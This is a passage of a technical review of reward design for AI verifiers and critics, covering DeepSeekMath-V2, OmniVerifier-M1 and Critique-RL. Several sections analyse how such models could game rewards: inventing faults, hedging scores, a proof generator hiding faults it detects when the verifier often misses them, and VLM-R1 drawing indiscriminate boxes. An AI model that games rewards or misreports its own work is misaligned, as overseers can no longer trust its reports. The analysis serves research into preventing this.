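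Other results suggest that the rationales did improve. Among the 12B judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 17.1% had a critique that disagreed with the human critique's core arguments, compared with 25.8% when Li and colleagues removed the rationale score from the reward. They also used the 12B judges to train a small Qwen3 policy. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, the policy's score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge and fell to 83.7% with the judge trained on verdicts alone.

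## DeepSeekMath-V2 and OmniVerifier-M1: checking the faults a verifier reports

R-Align and RationaleRM compare a judge's reasons with reference reasons. A reported fault can be checked more directly, because it is either in the work or not. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, checks mathematical proofs and uses a second model to review the faults its verifier reports. OmniVerifier-M1, from May 2026, checks images and uses a geometric rule to review the reported faults.

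### Scoring proofs by distance

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 proof problems from a mathematics contest website and had a model write and repeatedly refine proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

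The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It summarises the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|,

provided the output has the right format, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that is off by half a point still earns 0.5.

This partial credit changes the best answer for an uncertain verifier. Suppose the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to the experts having given a proof scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

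| Verifier's answer | Average distance reward | Average reward for an exact match only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The verifier gets the highest expected reward by answering 0.5, even though it assigns that score the lowest probability. In general, the expected distance reward is highest at the median of the verifier's probability distribution over scores, so 0.5 earns the most whenever 0 and 1 each have a probability below one half.

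A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the verifier found a small gap, or that it is uncertain whether the central step works. A score of 1 can also hide uncertainty, because a verifier that assigns a 55% probability to a proof being perfect and 45% to it being worthless should give the same score as one that is certain the proof is perfect. Rewards for stated probabilities are meant to preserve this information about the verifier's uncertainty.

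A reward can also depend on how close the verifier comes to locating a fault. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to name the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The reward is −1 if the verifier is wrong about whether a fault exists. Otherwise it is λ^d, where d is the number of steps between the verifier's answer and the correct one, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the correct step earns 1, a step one away earns 0.5 and a step two away earns 0.25.

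Under this reward, a verifier unsure which of two steps contains the fault does better to name one of them than a step in between. If the fault is equally likely to be in step 2 or step 6, naming step 2 gets an average reward of 0.53, while naming step 4 gets 0.25. But the reward does favour accepting solutions whose faults are hard to locate. Let L be the verifier's expected location reward when a solution is faulty. Reporting a fault then has a higher expected reward than accepting the solution only if the probability of a fault exceeds 2/(3 + L). That threshold is 50% for a verifier that always finds the exact step, but 62% when L is 0.25.

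Wu and colleagues raised their starting model's F1 score for judging whether solutions are sound from 75.5 to 83.1. Besides the distance reward, they used about 40,000 expert annotations and had the verifier imitate successful judgements, and they did not test the distance reward separately.

### Right scores with invented faults

The score reward depends only on the score. If a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, a verifier can give it 0, report a missing base case that is actually there, and still receive the full reward. Anyone who used that analysis to revise the proof would fix the wrong thing.

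Shao and colleagues noticed this gap and closed it in four steps.

1. They trained a first verifier with the score reward.
2. Mathematicians graded its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score.
3. A meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, using the same distance reward.
4. The verifier trained again, with its score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

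The second round of verifier training also included the graded analyses, so the resulting model can do both jobs.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The improvement may be larger among analyses that report faults, because an analysis that reports none gets full marks almost automatically. If half the analyses reported none, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

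However, the meta-verifier produced these grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. The rise therefore shows that the optimization worked on new proofs, but not whether mathematicians would have found fewer invented faults. The verifier might have learned to report faults that the meta-verifier can't refute, or to report fewer faults. Shao and colleagues already had experts grading analyses and could have settled this by having them grade a sample from each verifier without knowing which was which, but they report no such comparison.

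### Whether missed faults cost anything

The published instructions tell the meta-verifier to look only at the faults that an analysis reports. An analysis that finds no faults counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The grade is 0 if every reported fault is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, or none are reported, the grade is 1, unless the analysis is badly expressed or the score it gives the proof doesn't match the faults it lists, which lowers the grade to 0.5.

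The table multiplies these grades by the score reward.

| Analysis | Experts gave the proof 0.5 | Experts gave the proof 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No faults, score of 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No faults, same score as the experts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invented faults, same score as the experts | 0 | 0 |
| One real fault that justifies the experts' score | 1 | 1 |
| The same fault and an invented one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
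| Every fault in the proof | 1 | 1 |

The reward does not directly penalize a verifier for missing a fault. Reporting one fault that is clearly real is enough for the full reward, as long as that fault is serious enough to justify the score. But missing the decisive fault lowers the reward indirectly. If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier finds only a minor slip, it can score the proof 0.5 or score it 0 with too little justification, and both earn half the reward.

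The reward discourages thoroughness. A verifier that reports only one fault, which is certain to be valid, earns 1. If it adds a second fault that has an 80% chance of being valid, its expected reward falls to 0.9. RationaleRM's reward has the opposite weakness of encouraging long lists.

One fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but a writer who learns of one fault at a time needs more rounds of revision. For its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 partly makes up for incomplete fault reports by generating 64 analyses of every proof, since different analyses can report different faults.

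*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a meta-verifier that does penalise missed faults. Experts record the first fatal error in a proof and any repairable errors before it, and the meta-verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, grades with these records. A verifier scores 1 if it finds all the relevant errors without false alarms, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false alarms, 0.5 if it correctly rejects the proof but misses the main fault, and 0 if its verdict is wrong.

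This meta-verifier mostly compares the verifier's report with the experts' answer, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the harder task of judging whether a fault is real without such an answer. Using the experts' answer requires an expert annotation for every training proof. The scale also penalizes invented faults less than DeepSeek's does, since a verifier that rejects a bad proof because of a nonexistent fault still gets 0.5.

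On the same scale, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting correctly rejected 73.3% of the benchmark's invalid proofs, but its average credit on invalid proofs was 55.1%. Its correct rejections therefore earned about 0.75 on average, the credit a verifier gets for finding the fatal error and little else.

Kong and colleagues also trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another with the meta-verifier's grades, a comparison missing from DeepSeekMath-V2. The figures are percentages for 94 held-out proofs.

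| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Meta-verifier's grades | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, and all three columns count only verdicts. The grades raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 points, but that is fewer than five proofs even if nearly all 94 were invalid, so the difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek's score accuracy was unchanged, so the two results together are weak evidence that checking faults improves a proof verifier's verdicts. RationaleRM's gains on JudgeBench are better evidence that checking reasons can improve verdicts, though for a different task.

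### Rewarding honest self-assessment

DeepSeek built the verifier to train a proof generator. When Shao and colleagues prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore reward both parts of the response. The verifier scores the proof, and it also grades the self-assessment in the same way as the meta-verifier grades an analysis. If the format is right, the reward is

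0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward for the self-assessment × its grade).

The score reward now measures the distance between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The table gives the result for several responses.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims 1, reports no faults | 1.00 |
| 1 | Claims 0.5, invents a fault | 0.76 |
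| 0.5 | Admits 0.5, names a real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims 1, reports no faults | 0.50 |
| 0 | Admits 0, names a real fatal fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims 1, reports no faults | 0 |

With these weights, if the verifier finds a fault, the generator always earns more for having reported it than for having hidden it, but it earns even more for fixing it. The generator can't gain by writing a bad proof just to report its faults, because a worthless proof earns at most 0.24.

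The generator's self-assessment is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, though, and the verifier can be wrong. Suppose the generator detects a fatal fault, and the verifier has a probability m of missing it and scoring the proof 1. If the generator rates the proof as correct, its average reward is m. If it reports the fault, its reward is 0.24 when the verifier finds the fault and 0.76 when it doesn't, an average of 0.24 + 0.52m. Hiding the fault therefore gives a higher average reward when m is above one half. The median rule applies again, so the generator maximises its reward by predicting the verifier's score, which matches an honest assessment only where the verifier usually gets the score right.

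Shao and colleagues tested the self-assessments on problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They generated 32 proofs per problem and picked the one the generator had scored highest. The selected proofs received verifier scores well above the average of the 32. The test therefore measures whether the generator learned to predict the verifier's scores.

Experts graded the final system's contest proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that the training produced a good prover and that its verifier was useful. It is weaker evidence about any single reward term, because the results also depend on up to 16 rounds of revision per problem, and Shao and colleagues don't report results for a system trained without the self-assessment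 reward.

### Replacing the experts' labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues then automated the labeling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. When an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier reviews it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most reviews confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

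In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but give no figures.

This resembles training on a model's own majority vote, except that a few analyses that find a real fault can override many that miss it. The meta-verifier makes this possible, since without it a few analyses that report invented faults could also override the rest.

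The method works well for faults that the verifier finds occasionally. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses would all miss it less than 4% of the time. With a 1% chance, they would all miss it 53% of the time. A fault that the verifier never recognises always produces a label of 1, and training on that label rewards the verifier for accepting the proof. The meta-verifier can't correct this, because it reviews only reported faults.

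AdvancedMathBench suggests how large the remaining group might be. Kong and colleagues ran their final verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The other 15% of invalid proofs passed all eight checks. If the verifier missed each invalid proof 23% of the time at random, almost none would pass all eight, so most of the remaining errors are ones it makes repeatedly. The test set is small and DeepSeek's verifier is a different one, so DeepSeek's share could be higher or lower.

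### OmniVerifier-M1: marking the fault with a box

Checking a reported fault in a proof requires a reader who understands it, but a fault in an image often has a location, which a program can check. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to answer true or false to whether an image matches its prompt. If the answer is false, the verifier also draws a box around the part that is wrong. For example, if the prompt is "a red car beside a tree" and the image shows a blue car, the box should surround the car.

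The verifier gets the point for the box if the intersection over union of the two boxes is at least 0.6. Intersection over union is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares, for example, score exactly 0.6 when one is shifted sideways from the other by a quarter of its width.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained other verifiers to explain the fault in words. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, judged whether each explanation meant the same as a reference. They started from two models, OmniVerifier 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. OmniVerifier 7B, introduced in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025), had already learned from true-or-false labels, while Qwen3-VL 8B is a general model for images and text. ViVerBench tests true-or-false judgements of images.

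| Starting model | Fault report | ViVerBench accuracy (%) | Minutes per training step | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B | no further training | 65.0 | – | – |
| OmniVerifier 7B | box | 66.1 | 8.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniVerifier 7B | explanation | 66.2 | 10.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | untrained | 65.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | box | 67.1 | 8.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | explanation | 67.0 | 11.1 | 58.3 |

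Boxes and explanations give nearly the same accuracy, with a difference of 0.2 points or less that favours explanations for one model and boxes for the other. A third version, in which the verifier marks the fault with a single point, did equally well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes are better than explanations, but the real advantage is speed. Checking a box with a rule takes 0.021 milliseconds per sample, while checking an explanation with a language model takes 20.2, about a thousand times as long. The whole training step was only about a fifth shorter with boxes, presumably because most of the time goes into generating the verifier's outputs.

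It is also unclear how much, if anything, the fault reports contributed to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not train a verifier for the same number of steps with a reward for verdicts alone, and such a verifier might also have gained a point or two.

### Multiplying or separating the rewards

In these runs, a correct verdict on a faultless image earned 1 point. On a faulty image, the reward for the verdict was multiplied by the reward for the fault report. DeepSeekMath-V2 and RationaleRM use the same structure. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying the rewards slows learning, because the verifier has to reject a faulty image before it can learn anything about where the fault is.

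Suppose a verifier makes eight attempts at one faulty image, and any box it draws has a 20% chance of being right. The table shows how often at least one attempt earns a point, which GRPO needs for a training signal.

| Chance that the verifier rejects the faulty image | Groups with a signal, multiplied reward | Groups with a signal, box rewarded alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 83% |
| 60% | 64% | 83% |
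| 90% | 80% | 83% |

Multiplication therefore weakens the training signal for fault reports a lot while verdicts are poor and very little once they are good. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates for fault reports is at most the verdict accuracy times its value without multiplication. Their derivation assumes that correct verdicts and good boxes are independent, and it leaves out the comparison within groups. They describe the signal as nearly zero early in training, but that would require very poor verdicts, and both starting models were already right about 65% of the time on ViVerBench.

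The multiplied reward also distorts the verdict. Let p be the probability that an image is faulty and b the chance of drawing a good box if it is. The expected reward is pb for answering "false" and 1 − p for answering "true", so rejecting the image is the better choice only when p is above 1/(1 + b). With b at 20%, the verifier maximizes its expected reward by accepting any image unless p is above 83%. OPV's reward has a weaker form of this bias because it gives some credit for a correct rejection even when the fault is badly placed.

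To solve this, Zhang and colleagues split the task in two. Every image appears once with a reward only for the verdict, and each faulty image appears again with a reward only for the box. The table gives percentages, and a fault counts as located if the box reaches the 0.6 threshold. Each of the two location tests has 200 faulty images.

| Verifier | Located, synthetic images | Located, real images | ViVerBench |
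|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B, before | 29.0 | 26.5 | 65.0 |
| OmniVerifier 7B, multiplied | 54.5 | 49.5 | 66.1 |
| OmniVerifier 7B, separated | 71.0 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before | 37.5 | 32.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, multiplied | 66.5 | 60.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, separated | 78.0 | 72.5 | 68.0 |

Separation improved fault location by 11.5 to 17.5 points, well beyond sampling error, but improved verdicts by less than one point. Copying the faulty images makes the training batches 50% larger, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when both methods used batches of the same size.

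Some of the gain in locating faults may come from the test, because all its images are faulty, as they are in the box-only training task. The paper doesn't say whether a verifier had to reject an image before its box counted. But the separated verifiers also scored 1 to 2 points higher on RefCOCO, a standard test of finding a described object in a picture, which suggests that their ability to locate things did improve.

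The ViVerBench average doesn't show how much the results varied by subject. The separated reward raised OmniVerifier 7B's accuracy on counting from 52.7% to 71.0%, but lowered it on robotics from 72.8% to 58.9% and on static physics from 52.5% to 46.7%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy changed less but also fell on robotics and static physics. Training on boxes may help most when a fault has a clear location and lower accuracy when it doesn't.

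Separation brings back a problem that the multiplied reward was designed to solve, and these tests don't measure it. A verifier that rejects an image because of the sky, when the fault is in the car, still gets the full reward for its verdict, because the reward no longer requires the verdict and the box to agree.

Adding the rewards is a compromise between the two. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) uses a weighted sum of rewards for the right answer and for the boxes that mark the evidence. A correct rejection with a bad box still receives some reward, which weakens the bias towards accepting. But a verifier that draws a box only after rejecting an image would still learn nothing about location from the faults it missed. Separation solves that problem by asking for the box whatever the verdict.

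Zhang and colleagues used the separated Qwen3-VL verifier to guide image editing. The verifier marks a region with a box and writes an instruction, an editing model changes the image, and the process repeats up to ten times. On T2I-CoreBench, a test of complicated image prompts, this raised one image generator's score from 58.9% to 69.0%, compared with 62.9% using the untrained Qwen3-VL. With a stronger generator, GPT-Image-1.5, the scores were 78.2% without guidance, 78.7% with the untrained verifier and 80.0% with the trained one. Training made the verifier's guidance more useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better boxes and how much from better verdicts.

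### Whether a rule prevents reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues say that using a rule to check the boxes "inherently" prevents reward hacking. A rule does prevent one form of it, because the verifier can't earn the point for a bad fault report by wording it persuasively, as it might if a language model were grading.

The OmniVerifier-M1 experiments don't test the broader claim, because they didn't measure reward hacking. The verifiers trained with the language model improved as much on ViVerBench as the ones trained with boxes, so there was no visible hacking for the rule to prevent.

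Other work shows that models can hack box rewards. *VLM-R1* (2025) trained a model to find objects in images with a reward based on mean average precision, the usual measure of accuracy for this task. The model learned to draw many indiscriminate boxes, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results. An extra reward term aimed at redundant boxes largely stopped this. The document model avoids a similar problem by matching each true box to only one predicted box, so if the model draws five near-identical boxes, four count against it.

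OmniVerifier-M1's rule is harder to exploit because it compares a single predicted box with the true one. Drawing a box around the whole image earns the reward only when the fault fills at least 60% of it. The version that uses points is easier to exploit, since a point in the centre of the image earns the reward whenever the faulty region covers the centre.

A box also shows where a fault is but not what it is. A verifier that marks the blue car because it judges the wheels to be wrong earns the same reward as one that recognises that the colour is wrong. This matters for editing because the verifier must also write an instruction, such as "make the car red", which the box reward doesn't check.

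The training images allow another shortcut. Zhang and colleagues made some of the faulty images by removing an object from a photograph and having a program fill the gap. The prompt describes the original photograph, and the true box marks where the object was. A verifier could find that place from traces of the filling, such as a blurred texture, without comparing the image with the prompt, and it would earn one point for the verdict and another for the box. This may sometimes be the easiest way to reach an overlap of 0.6, because the prompt may not say exactly where the missing object should be.

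The gains on ViVerBench and RefCOCO suggest that the verifiers learned more than this. A direct test would be to fill in a patch of empty background in images that still match their prompts, and count how often the verifier rejects these images and marks the patch.

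## Critique-RL: rewarding a critic for the improvement that follows

DeepSeekMath-V2 and OmniVerifier-M1 reward a verifier for reporting real faults, whether or not the report helps anyone repair the work. A developer can instead reward a critic for how the answer changes after its feedback. Xi, Huang and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tested three such rewards in *Critique-RL* (2025). All three produced unsatisfactory critics, and the researchers fixed this mainly by adding a reward for correctly judging whether the original answer was right.

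### The loop

The method uses two models, an actor that answers questions and a critic that comments on the answers.

1. The actor answers a mathematics question.
2. The critic judges each step of the answer, gives a verdict on the final result and writes feedback.
3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revised answer.
4. A checker compares both answers with the key and gives each a mark of 1 or 0.

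Only the critic learns from the rewards. The actor has already learned to answer questions and to revise its answers in response to critiques, and it stays fixed. The critic starts by imitating critiques from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Xi and colleagues filter these critiques by whether the resulting revision was correct, so the method needs an answer key but no critiques from people or stronger models.

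### Three rewards for improvement

Let m be the mark of the first answer and m′ the mark of the revision. The revision reward is m′, and the difference reward is m′ − m. The repair reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

| First answer | Revision | Revision reward | Difference reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
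| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xi and colleagues compared them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic.

The revision and difference rewards made the critic too conservative. Its feedback led the actor to keep its answers, so the actor made fewer correct answers wrong but fixed few additional wrong ones. The repair reward led the critic to favor changes, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but still made some correct answers wrong.

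None of the rewards taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each made its verdicts more accurate on one kind of answer and less accurate on the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because the rewards depend on the actor's answers, not on the critic's verdict.

The damage was small in absolute terms. In the training curves in the ICLR version of the paper (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the rate of repaired answers stays between about 8% and 12%, and the rate of spoiled answers between about 1.8% and 2.6%. These appear to be shares of all answers, because the difference between them roughly matches the gain in accuracy. Even the critic whose feedback encouraged changes repaired more answers than it spoiled, but it helped less than a critic that correctly identified wrong answers.

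### Two critics that cannot discriminate

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of reward matters. Suppose 70% of the actor's first answers are right. Critic A approves every answer, so the actor changes none. Critic B objects to every answer, and the actor then keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones.

With critic B, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the actor's final answers are right answers it kept, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 are wrong answers it corrected. The table adds a critic C that approves every right answer and no wrong ones, and whose objections are as useful as B's.

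| Critic | Revision reward | Difference reward | Repair reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approves everything | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 70% |
| B, objects to everything | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.202 | 30% |
| C, always gives the right verdict | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 100% |

Of the two undiscriminating critics, A earns more than B under the revision and difference rewards but less under the repair reward. The failures on GSM8K follow the same pattern.

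All three rewards are highest for C, so in principle they encourage discrimination, but the incentive is weak. Under the repair reward, a critic that already objects to everything can gain only 0.028 by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. The signal is also noisy. A critic that correctly objects to a wrong answer gets nothing 70% of the time, because the actor fails to repair the answer. If the critic wrongly objects to a right answer, the revision reward still gives it the full point 80% of the time.

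The rewards also favour some verdicts that are probably wrong by the critic's own estimate. Let q be the critic's probability that an answer is right. With the actor in this example, objecting has a 0.2q probability of spoiling a right answer and a 0.3(1 − q) probability of repairing a wrong one. Under the revision reward, objecting has the higher expected reward when q is below 60%. Under the repair reward, spoiling an answer loses only 0.2 points, so the threshold rises to 88%, and a critic that is 80% sure an answer is right still has a higher expected reward if it objects.

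These thresholds also suggest that the revision reward doesn't always make critics conservative. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has the same q for every answer, equal to the actor's overall accuracy. The 3B actor gets 66% of the GSM8K test questions right, which is above the 60% threshold, so approving everything gets more reward than objecting to everything. On MATH, it gets only 37% right. If the actor kept and repaired answers at the same rates as on GSM8K, the revision reward would favour objecting to everything. Xi and colleagues report comparing the three rewards only on GSM8K, so this prediction remains untested.

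### Why the revision and difference rewards are equivalent

The revision and difference rewards give the critic the same training signal on average. The derivation below is this report's own and does not come from the paper.

Take one question and one first answer. Let π(c) be the probability that the critic writes critique c, and r(c) the average mark of the revisions that follow it. The expected update under the revision reward is the sum over all critiques of

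π(c) · r(c) · ∇log π(c),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the critic's parameters. The difference reward replaces r(c) with r(c) − m. The actor wrote the first answer before the critic wrote anything, so m is the same for every critique, and the change to the update is

−m · Σ π(c) ∇log π(c) = −m · Σ ∇π(c) = −m · ∇1 = 0.

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1, whatever the parameters are.

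A quantity subtracted from the reward in this way is called a baseline. It leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. Training a second network to supply the baseline, which GRPO avoids, roughly doubles the memory needed, as *What Broke & Why* points out. The first answer's mark usually predicts the revision's mark well without a second network, since most revisions leave the mark unchanged.

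Critique-RL uses RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts from each sample's reward the average reward of the other samples in its group. If all the critiques in a group are of the same first answer, m cancels, so the two rewards give identical advantages.

The repair reward multiplies the revision reward by 0.2 whenever the first answer is right. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the critic learns a fifth as much from cases where the actor keeps a right answer or changes it to a wrong one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the factor in groups that share a first answer, and all three rewards would give the same advantages.

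The same reasoning applies to more elaborate schemes such as *ReCrit* (2026), which sets a separate weight for each of the four outcomes, with the largest reward for repairing a wrong answer and the largest penalty for spoiling a right one. *ReCrit* argues that a reward for final correctness alone can't encourage repairs without also encouraging unnecessary changes. In Critique-RL's loop, though, the average update would depend on only two gaps in reward: the gap between keeping and spoiling a right answer, and the gap between repairing a wrong answer and leaving it wrong. If the gaps are equal, the scheme is a rescaled revision reward. Changing their ratio makes the critic more or less likely to object, which is useful if spoiled answers are especially harmful, but it doesn't directly reward the critic for identifying which answers are wrong.

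### Rewarding verdicts first

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages of 500 steps each.

In the first stage, the critic receives the binary correctness reward for its verdict on the first answer, regardless of the actor's revision. An imbalance between right and wrong answers could mislead the critic, as it can mislead a pointwise judge, but the critic's verdicts improved on both right and wrong answers.

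In the second stage, the critic's reward is

m′ + w × (verdict reward),

minus a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model. The revision reward encourages useful feedback, while the other two terms preserve the critic's ability to discriminate.

The paper gives w as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. In the example above, critic C's lead over critic A is 0.09 points without the verdict reward, 0.15 with w = 0.2 and 0.36 with w = 0.9. The threshold for objecting falls from 60% to 56% with w = 0.2 and to 52% with w = 0.9, closer to the 50% at which an honest verdict would change.

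### Results on the training tasks

The table compares critics that work with the same actor. Xi and colleagues trained on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and tested on held-out questions from each. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward a critic based on the actor's results. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CTRL for code. "Final" is the percentage of revised answers that are correct, and "verdicts" is the percentage of first answers that the critic judges correctly.

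| Model size | Critic | MATH final | MATH verdicts | GSM8K final | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA final | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| 3B | Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| 3B | Retroformer | 44.5 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 58.4 |
| 3B | CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| 3B | Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
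| 7B | None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| 7B | Imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| 7B | Retroformer | 52.3 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 77.1 | 63.4 | 70.6 |
| 7B | CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| 7B | Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.7 | 78.1 |

Critique-RL scores highest in every column. The headline gain of 9.0 points for the 7B model is measured against using no critic. Critique-RL's average lead over CTRL is 3.9 points at 7B and 3.6 at 3B. Its lead in verdicts is larger, averaging 9 to 11 points, as expected since the method rewards verdicts directly.

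The GSM8K result for the 3B model is probably somewhat lucky. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six slightly different settings, such as w = 0.88 instead of 0.90, and concluded that the method isn't sensitive to them. But all six alternatives score between 74.2% and 74.7%, compared with 75.9% for the chosen setting. Such a small change in w should have almost no effect, so a typical run probably scores about 74.5%. That would reduce the lead over CTRL from 5.3 points to 3.9, which is still substantial.

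A developer could train the actor instead of a critic. On MATH, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 7B actor to 49.8%, and a majority vote over three of its answers reached 52.4%. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5%, only 1.9 points below Critique-RL. But developers can use a separate critic with other actors.

### What each stage contributes

Xi and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method for the 3B critic.

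| Training after imitation | MATH final | MATH verdicts | AQuA final | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both, with the difference reward in the second | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
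| Both, with the repair reward in the second | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The difference reward should be equivalent to the full method's revision reward, because both optimise the accuracy of the revision, as derived above. The gaps between the two versions, 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, are therefore probably noise, and they help estimate how much results vary by chance. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so 2.8 points is seven questions. Xi and colleagues instead suggest that the revision reward does slightly better because it optimises the revision's accuracy directly.

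By that standard, the AQuA accuracies can't separate most of these versions. MATH, with 5,000 questions, is more informative. Leaving out the second stage lowers accuracy there by 2.7 points, which is good evidence that rewarding verdicts alone isn't enough. The first stage raised the share of correct verdicts by 12.2 points but final accuracy by only 1.7. A critic can learn to recognize a wrong answer without learning to explain how to fix it. Xi and colleagues give an example in which the first-stage critic notices an error but makes a poor suggestion, and the actor's revision is wrong again.

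The evidence for the first stage is weaker. Leaving it out lowers the MATH score by 1.0 point, but the critic trained only with the combined reward still beats CTRL by 1.5 points, and its verdicts are correct 10.4 points more often. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including a verdict reward at all, with a smaller benefit, if any, from training on it first. The full method also had twice as many training steps as either stage alone, and further training helps, since repeating both stages raised MATH accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0%.

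Replacing the revision reward with the repair reward also made little difference, although the repair reward had produced a very different critic when used alone. The example suggests that the exact definition of improvement matters less once the reward includes verdicts. With w = 0.2, critic A earns 0.28 under the repair reward and critic B earns 0.26, so critic B's strategy of objecting to everything is no longer the better one.

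Other experiments support combining the two rewards. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained a critic for a model that writes websites, first on discrimination and then on the improvement that followed its feedback. The system scored 41.5 on one benchmark and 38.9% on another, compared with 38.0 and 34.6% when the critic's reward depended only on improvement. Rewarding only discrimination also did worse than the combination.

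*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that a verdict reward does not measure whether the steps of a critique are sound. The researchers had a model revise the answer several times with each critique and added the estimated quality of the revisions to the verdict reward. This improved both the critiques and the model's own answers on MATH-500.

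*ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, also adds the two kinds of reward. The critic scores the first answer, and the score should be high if the answer is right and low if it is wrong. The critic's feedback earns a reward only if it leads to a visible improvement, which discourages generic comments.

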